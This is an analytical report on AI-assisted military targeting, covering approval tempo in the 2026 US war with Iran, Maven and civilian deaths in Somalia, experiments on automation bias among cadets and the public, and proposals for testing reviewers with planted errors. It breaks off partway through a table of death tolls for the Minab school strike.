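The United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The time available for each approval depends on how many teams share the work:

seconds per approval = (number of teams × 86,400) / number of approvals

| Teams working at any one time | Time per target, with 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
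|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |

The table assumes that each target needs one decision and that nobody takes a break. Keeping twenty teams at work around the clock would take sixty teams in eight-hour shifts. A commander might approve a group of related targets together, such as the radars and launchers of one air-defence site. The Pentagon has not said how many people approved strikes that day, so any row could be close to the truth.

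Even 86 seconds would not prove that the review was careless, because forces prepare many targets months before a planned campaign and the last approval may only confirm that nothing has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty teams handle 1,000 targets in 24 hours and that 800 of these passed vetting and legal review long ago. If each of those needs a five-minute check, the checks take 4,000 of the teams' 28,800 minutes, which leaves 124 minutes for each of the other 200 targets.

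The same average can also hide a hurried review. If those 200 new targets all reached one headquarters within two hours, and it had two teams, each target would get 72 seconds, even though the average for the whole day would still be 29 minutes.

A target file prepared early can go out of date before it is used. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in Minab that US intelligence maps still showed as part of a military base, according to a preliminary military assessment cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The quick final check may be the only chance to notice that a site has changed since its file was prepared.

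The pace fell after the first day. Democracy Now! reported that the US government claimed 11,000 targets by the 32nd day, an average of 344 a day. At that rate, one approver would have had about four minutes for each target, and twenty teams sharing the work would have had about 84 minutes. But a force uses up its prepared targets as a campaign goes on, and the new ones have had less scrutiny beforehand, so a slower day in the fourth week could be harder on reviewers than the first day.

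The tempo was still exceptional by recent standards. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* cites an analysis by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, of the first 100 hours of the US and Israeli campaign in Iran. The two countries declared that they had hit more targets in that time than the US-led coalition hit in the first six months of its campaign against the Islamic State. The campaigns had different aims, and Iran has far more fixed military sites, so software explains only part of the difference.

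Palantir attributes much of the gain to its software. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the Iran war, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target would have fallen from between 52 and 104 hours to 2.4 minutes.

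Sankar was describing planning rather than approval, and he has a product to sell. One person can hardly have interpreted the images, vetted the intelligence, estimated the civilian harm and given the legal advice for 2,000 targets in two weeks. The figure is more plausible if that person only combined other people's work, but in that case it leaves out most of the labour.

It is also unclear how many strikes relied on Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The news report he links to dates from 20 March, when the official total was below 11,000, so it cannot be the source of the 13,500 figure. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says more cautiously that Maven was in widespread use. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop would be true however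 much time the human had for review.

### The records that would settle it

An investigator would learn more from the history of each file than from the overall rate. They would need the dates of the nomination, the vetting and the latest image, and the name of whoever approved each step. Software logs could show how long the last reviewer had the file open and whether they looked at the original imagery. A long time on screen would prove little, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it. But if a reviewer approved 300 files in a shift, opened no images and refused nothing, it would be hard to argue that the review was careful.

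The records should also show which targets came from a model and which version of it the force was using. US commands appear not to have always tracked this. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the US military later accepted responsibility and that an Air Force general sent the student's family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked US Central Command whether AI had played a part in the targeting, the command first said there was no indication that it had. It later said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that its own technology chief had said Maven helped with.

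Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Central Command's first answer may have meant only that nobody had checked. Jessica Dorsey, the critic of casualty thresholds, argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. Without a record of which strikes used AI, a military cannot work out whether those strikes go wrong more or less often than others.

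### Decision times in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is thinner. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had cut decision times there from hours to minutes. Manson describes a case after the Russian invasion of 2022 in which American analysts spotted what they thought was a mobile missile launcher and passed its location to the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later.

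The Ukrainian decision, the preparation of a weapon and its flight must all have fit into those 18 minutes, so approval took only part of that time. Washington called such locations "points of interest" rather than targets because it did not want to become a direct participant in the war. The Ukrainians therefore had to decide for themselves whether the object was a lawful target. Unless they made an independent check with their own drone, the strike relied solely on the American identification, even though both governments were involved.

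Speed can also make a strike like this safer. A launcher can drive off in a few minutes, and a crew that waits an hour may hit an empty field or people who have since parked there. The same 18 minutes would be much harder to defend for an office building that will still be there next week. A limit on the pace of approvals should therefore distinguish between mobile and fixed targets.

### Somalia before and after Maven

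The most direct attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the arrival of AI concerns Somalia, where the United States has fought the armed group al-Shabaab for more than a decade. Manson had reported that Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published by The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars, uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the article and gives the figures used to calculate the deaths per strike below.

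| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The increase in deaths per strike is less certain, because the shares in the last row amount to roughly 9 strikes before and a little over 30 after, and a standard significance test on numbers this small would not rule out chance.

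The larger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that air strikes rose sharply after the designation. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, even someone who posed no threat to the United States, and fewer agencies had to vet the target first. The administration also moved approval further down the chain of command, and the military made more use of private contractors.

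About eight months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from Maven's. A better test would compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the same months a year later. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Strikes had begun to rise before Maven arrived and were still rising afterwards.

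Other evidence points towards the rules. The Intercept (2025) reported that civilian casualty counts also rose across other US war zones, including Afghanistan and Yemen, after Trump relaxed the rules. Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, though, so the wars there don't clearly separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a later study in which an Arab journalists' network examined 884 air operations and linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorisation and on how much harm commanders could accept.

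The counts are also uncertain. Several forces carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it is therefore risky to infer an American role from a Somali government statement that mentions international partners. More importantly, the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that the role of AI is nearly impossible to establish from a large sample. He concludes more firmly that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

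His article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Africa Command said at the time that its strikes had killed no civilians, and that al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and coerced local people into making false claims. But Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply contains no figures.

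Some of the study's figures describe an early stage of the technology. Manson writes that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 percent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. The models might have done better in Somalia, where these figures were not measured, because engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Manson also says the models improved markedly during US support for Ukraine, so the figures don't describe the models of 2026. They do show that the military put the software into use while it was still unreliable. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, calls Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

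Researchers could not easily repeat the comparison with today's software. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports at least 104 US strikes there between January and the end of November 2026, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### Does faster targeting spare civilians?

Supporters of these systems expect them to protect civilians. The Israeli army says its tools make intelligence more precise and reduce errors. RUSI accepts that, in theory, machine learning could let analysts combine sources and reach much more accurate decisions. Manson found that many of Maven's early backers shared this hope, including some who worked on it because they knew how often the US made mistakes in war.

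Automation could plausibly help protect civilians. A program that compares new images with old ones could warn a planner that a wall now separates a school from a barracks. Faster work could also give people more time to check targets. If Sankar's figures are right, a force could spend an extra hour independently checking every target and still work about 50 times as fast as the planners of 2003. Whether civilians benefit depends on whether the force uses the time it saves to check targets or to produce more of them.

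Published evidence for the benefit is scarce. Manson reports that American analysts were far better than the Ukrainians at finding Russian missile launchers. This shows that the US system was good at finding military equipment in that war, but not that fewer civilians died. No armed force appears to have released a comparison of similar strikes with and without the software.

Better detection can add to the danger if identification does not keep up. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, Shabibi reports. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected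 a vehicle, but by Barakat's account its occupants were misidentified, and the quick detection left little time to find out who they were.

People also misidentify targets under time pressure when no model is involved. In April 2018 a US drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam in a pickup truck. Observers had spent the day recording everyone who got in or out, but they mistook the woman and child for a man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a rushed attack followed months of target development. The long preparation did not prevent the error because nobody had time to resolve the last and most important doubt.

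Total harm also depends on the number of strikes. In the Somali data, strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, so average deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths level. Software that halved the error rate would not have been enough. Defenders can reply that the additional strikes may shorten a war or replace a ground assault that would have killed more people. That may be true in particular battles, but more accurate detection is not evidence for this strategic claim.

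### The Lantos Commission hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Several witnesses argued that human approval may no longer amount to control. Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that shortening the process makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

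The argument is convincing as a point about evidence, since a log that records only "approved" looks the same whether or not the officer studied the file. But the button still identifies the person responsible and gives that person a reason to be careful.

The commission's opening example suggests that time may not be the most important condition. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison decided in moments, but he could see the man's face, whereas an officer with half an hour, a map label and a one-page brief might have approved the attack.

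Other witnesses cautioned against blaming the software for everything. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation, said that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. If commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian harm, he said, the machine works within a limit that people set. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, and to pay less attention to how autonomous it is. He warned that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs.

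Mysyshyn proposed testing, under realistic time pressure, whether operators can interrupt the system. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of "all these 1000s of strikes", and called for reviews that compare the intended targets with what the weapons hit. Such reviews may be harder for the department now than they would have been a few years ago. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that funding had ended for a platform for managing data on civilian harm, and that some of the staff who worked on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs.

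Klasing proposed a modest change to the law that requires the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties. The report would also have to state whether AI contributed to each incident. Commands would first have to record when they use AI, since Central Command could not say whether it had used AI in the strike that killed Al-Rawi.

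## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The earlier arithmetic about second reviewers assumed, only for illustration, that each person catches 60 percent of wrong nominations. Several research teams have tried to measure how people respond when a machine gives bad advice about a target. Their results differ widely, and the difference seems to depend partly on whether people could check the evidence themselves.

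### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it. It can lead an officer to make errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a clinic because the software gave no warning about it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both can lead to deaths. For automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which faulty automatic identification contributed to Patriot batteries firing on friendly aircraft. For aversion, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes,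 an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

In targeting, the harm from aversion depends on what the machine has recommended. If an officer distrusts the nomination of an enemy launcher and refuses the strike, the launcher may escape. Distrusting a warning that a building has become a school may lead the officer to approve a strike that kills the children inside.

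Workload and time pressure encourage automation bias because accepting a label is quicker than checking it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle technical detail and give people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike is legal. But an officer who no longer looks at the images may lack the evidence needed to doubt the label.

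People also become less watchful when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An improved model may therefore bring less benefit than its test results suggest. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 nominations and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, so 4 get through. If a better model is wrong in only 5, but a less watchful reviewer catches 20 percent of them, 4 still get through.

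Aversion can begin with a visible failure, after which users may distrust a system that is normally reliable. Fear of blame could lead an officer to either accept or reject the software's recommendation. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has to defend that choice alone, while one who follows it can cite its output. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may make refusing a strike easier than approving one.

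### Friend or enemy aircraft

The 2026 comparison by Kahn and colleagues is the most direct published test of these tendencies in future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed an online exercise in identifying aircraft. The course director had emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

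Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then completed five practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. In the ten main rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

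| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer on bad AI advice, easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Advised rounds in which the person changed the answer | 14% | 23% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

The estimates in the second row are adjusted for practice score, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. Their 95 percent ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates of automation bias, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct.

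The cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but the reason is less clear. They had more training in both AI and military decisions. They also all attended one selective American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap made little difference to a task about aircraft shapes, but they accept that they cannot prove the effect of training.

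Kahn and colleagues' result for algorithm aversion is less informative than it looks. They report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, with almost no difference between the groups. For the cadets, the figure is 229 of 516. But 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, and the advice should have been correct in only about half of them, or 258. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 199 of those 258 were already right and needed no change. That would leave about 30 of the 229 as genuine rejections, out of 59 rounds in which a cadet needed correcting. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

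The larger survey behind the comparison group covered about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into one index, and compared the scores with people's reliance on AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to 25 percent partway up, then fell to 16 percent at the top. They suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it, while experts know its limits.

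Other influences were also modest. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised it by 1.7. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Half the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and these figures mainly show who is open to influence.

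### When people cannot check the evidence

An earlier pair of experiments found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 people online to take part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

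The robot's opinions were random and contradicted the participant half the time. Participants were warned that it could make mistakes and reminded that errors could kill children, but they still changed their identification in 58 percent of disagreements in the laboratory and 67 percent online. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

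People were most likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent also deferred more often. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and online, even a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box led people to change their answers in 65 percent of disagreements.

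The aircraft results look less different when switching is measured as a share of disagreements. The task had two possible answers and the advice was random, so the adviser contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, the public's overall switching rate of 23 percent means that they switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements. The same calculation gives about 28 percent for the cadets.

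Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, and bad AI advice misled them much less often. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people could not look again at the symbol they had seen for less than a second. The tasks and participants also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an officer who receives a one-page brief without the original image is in a similar position to the people in the drone simulation.

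Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and their participants had no relevant expertise. Their study also had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a colleague. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for a human analyst and an AI. People's apparent deference to machines may therefore be partly a general willingness to take advice.

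### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, examined more of the approval decision than aircraft identification alone. It used a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

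Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa and one of the researchers, summarises the findings in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

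The result matters because lawyers and ethicists often assume that officers will defer to the machine. But officers' willingness to approve a strike does not measure their accuracy. Refusing an AI recommendation is right if the target is a bus but a mistake if it is a real launcher. A force whose officers are generally sceptical of software could still miss most of the software's errors.

The finding also seems to conflict with testimony that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each name, but the two are compatible if the officers were following a policy. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They point out that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure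 may approve many wrong targets without any personal bias, and training that officer to be more sceptical would not change the procedure.

Australian researchers observed how people behaved in simulated decisions about lethal force. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that participants may sometimes have given the software's data no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume. The pilot study did not fully control for other influences, and the researchers recommended a more rigorous experiment. If the finding holds, adding a civilian-protection warning to a screen will not be enough, because some users will ignore it.

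An adviser can also influence the moral side of a decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

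Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their answer after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. The share was 49 percent when the assistant was a robot and 48 percent when it was a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, although neither recommendation contained new facts about the situation. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

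The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so these changes do not count as errors. Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot rule out that some might have changed their minds simply because they had to answer again. But the result is relevant to the commander's judgement of proportionality, because a recommendation that stresses only one side could influence the commander even if every number in it is correct.

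There is less evidence about senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust was affected by the system's technical performance, how a force would use it, and human oversight. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether these officers would notice a wrong target.

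### What the laboratory leaves out

In these experiments, mistakes killed nobody, and participants did not have to explain them to a superior. Real stakes could make officers more careful, but exhaustion and fear could make them less so. Most participants had a few minutes of practice, while an officer may use the same system for months. The cadets were an exception because they spent three months with their robot, but the researchers then tested them on an imaginary dilemma.

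The experiments also asked people to decide alone, but a commander can ask an analyst to look again or hear an objection from a lawyer. Those colleagues may catch an error or add to the pressure to agree. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams to test how military procedures affect the decision.

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than any sensible force would accept. Participants got no feedback during the main rounds, so they could not learn how often it was wrong or come to trust it after a long run of correct answers. Errors should be rarer in real use, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people are less alert to rare errors. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often a reviewer would miss errors six months into using a normally reliable system.

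The aircraft results also don't cover errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In targeting, these errors may be more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to look for a clinic that never appeared on the screen. The advice in these experiments was also a short verdict, whereas a language model can write a fluent case for a strike. That might persuade a reviewer more effectively, or it might give the reviewer more claims to check.

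### Remedies that researchers have tried

The aircraft and drone experiments all asked participants to commit to a judgement before they saw the machine's answer, and participants still often gave way. In the drone simulation they abandoned their own answer in most disagreements, so this safeguard is not sufficient on its own. It may still help, but we can't tell from these experiments because none included a group that saw the machine's answer first. A written first judgement would also leave a useful record. If an officer writes "bus", sees the label "launcher" and then approves the strike, an investigator can see that the software may have changed the officer's mind.

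Holbrook and colleagues propose two stronger versions, one that makes people deliberate for a set period before the advice appears and one that shows the advice only when they ask for it. They tested neither. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals, and an officer targeting a moving missile launcher may respond differently.

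Explaining the machine's recommendations has had mixed results. In the Israeli study, more detail about the recommendation reduced aversion to it, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that the detail encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But accepting a recommendation more readily helps only when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encouraged users to verify the output independently.

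An explanation such as "long vehicle near a military road" would fit a fuel truck as well as a launcher. A reviewing officer would learn more from the original image, its date and the reason the system ruled out a truck. A useful test would give reviewers explanations for both correct and incorrect labels and measure whether the explanations helped them tell the two apart.

General warnings about uncertainty seem to have little effect. The robot in the drone simulation told participants that it was fallible, and most still deferred to it. Statements about testing had more effect on the West Point cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as having undergone "extensive testing" as for one described as still in testing. The young members of the public responded almost equally to both.

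Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such claims about testing are true in real life. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were giving more weight to a label unrelated to accuracy. An accreditation notice on a targeting screen could mislead careful officers in the same way if the system was tested in deserts and the unit is fighting in snow.

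Another kind of display would show the machine's confidence in each detection. That number is useful only if it matches how often the machine is right. Of 100 vehicles that the system labels "launcher" with 90 percent confidence, about 90 should be launchers. If only 70 are, the display makes the reviewer too confident in the labels, including the 30 wrong ones. A force should check this match separately for each region and type of object, as it should with overall accuracy.

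Training is the most hopeful explanation for the cadets' performance, but the comparison did not test training. A proper trial would randomly assign some officers to a course, give all of them the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, and test them again months later. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found is a reason to be careful with short introductory courses. If a little familiarity makes people overconfident, a one-hour demonstration that mostly shows the software succeeding could make them worse reviewers. But Horowitz and Kahn's survey only compared people who already differed in experience, so it does not show that a course would have this effect.

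A second reviewer who just follows the first won't catch errors the first missed, and people readily followed human advisers in the experiments. In the survey of nine countries, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive testing and training. In the moral dilemma, human advice influenced the cadets about as much as the robot's did.

### Measuring vigilance with planted errors

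A force could directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones. Airport security services do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In the aircraft experiments, too, the researchers knew which advice was wrong.

Suppose a headquarters plants 20 false nominations in a month and its reviewers reject 12. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 81 percent. If it plants 200 and they reject 120, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent.

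The result also gives an estimate of the real errors that got through. If *c* is the catch rate,

real errors missed = real errors caught × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors (*c* = 0.6) and also reject 30 real nominations that prove to be wrong, they probably missed about 20 other real errors. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A launcher placed in the middle of a lake, for example, is easy to spot. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors but only 30 percent of the real ones, the same 30 rejections mean that they missed 70 real errors.

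A fair test needs planted files with valid targets as well as files with errors, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a known clinic removed from a map. The files should also vary, because reviewers will learn to recognise a standard test file and may review only those carefully.

Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous because the software would have to stop each one before it reached a weapon, even if every reviewer approved it, and then remove it from the database. Mixing false files with old cases during exercises is safer, but reviewers who know they are in an exercise may be more alert. The headquarters would also need to decide how to use reviewers' scores. The exercise achieves little if nobody acts on a low score, but if a low score ends an officer's career, officers may refuse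 doubtful but genuine targets or try to find out which files are tests.

### The cost in time

Officers can object that these measures take time they do not have. Speed is much of the reason for buying the software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI could reduce work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. While a second analyst studies the image of a missile launcher, the crew that found it may lose track of it, and the launcher may fire on a city.

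Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that speed can turn human judgement into a procedure. She says reviewers need enough training, time, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation. Without these, human approval still slows a force down but loses much of its value.

The time required also varies with the measure. A first judgement may take only seconds, as participants in the aircraft experiment identified each plane in 10 seconds or less. Training and most tests with planted errors take place away from live strikes. A second look at the evidence takes longer. At two minutes for each of 1,000 targets, it would add about 33 hours of work, or just over four eight-hour shifts. That is manageable for a large headquarters planning strikes on fixed sites, provided it has the trained people, but may be impossible for a small team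 tracking a moving launcher.

Delay may also limit the destruction caused by lawful strikes, whether or not it helps reviewers catch errors. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often spared lawful targets because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. Even if reviewers caught every error, they would approve many more strikes, and total destruction could grow without any breach of the law. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would do much less damage without the software.

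## Where did the error enter in strikes that went wrong?

Investigators of a mistaken strike have to work out which fact was false, who relied on it and who could have noticed. There is enough detail about six cases from 1999 to 2026 to try this. In four, American forces mistakenly attacked a school, an embassy, a hospital and an aid worker's car. In the other two, a computer's calculation or classification contributed to the deaths of friendly troops. Official findings exist for the five older cases, but the US investigation of the most recent and deadliest, the Minab school strike, is still secret.

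### The attack on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images taken afterwards showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

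The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the physical evidence points strongly to American missiles. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) describes a video that CNN traced to a nearby construction site. It shows what experts identified as a probable Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base as a huge plume of smoke rises from the direction of the school. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump suggested that Iran might also have some, but no US official has offered evidence.

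Published death tolls differ:

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in March | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Iranian authorities, speaking to the New York Times in March | at least 175 | no separate figure |
| Prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg investigation, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

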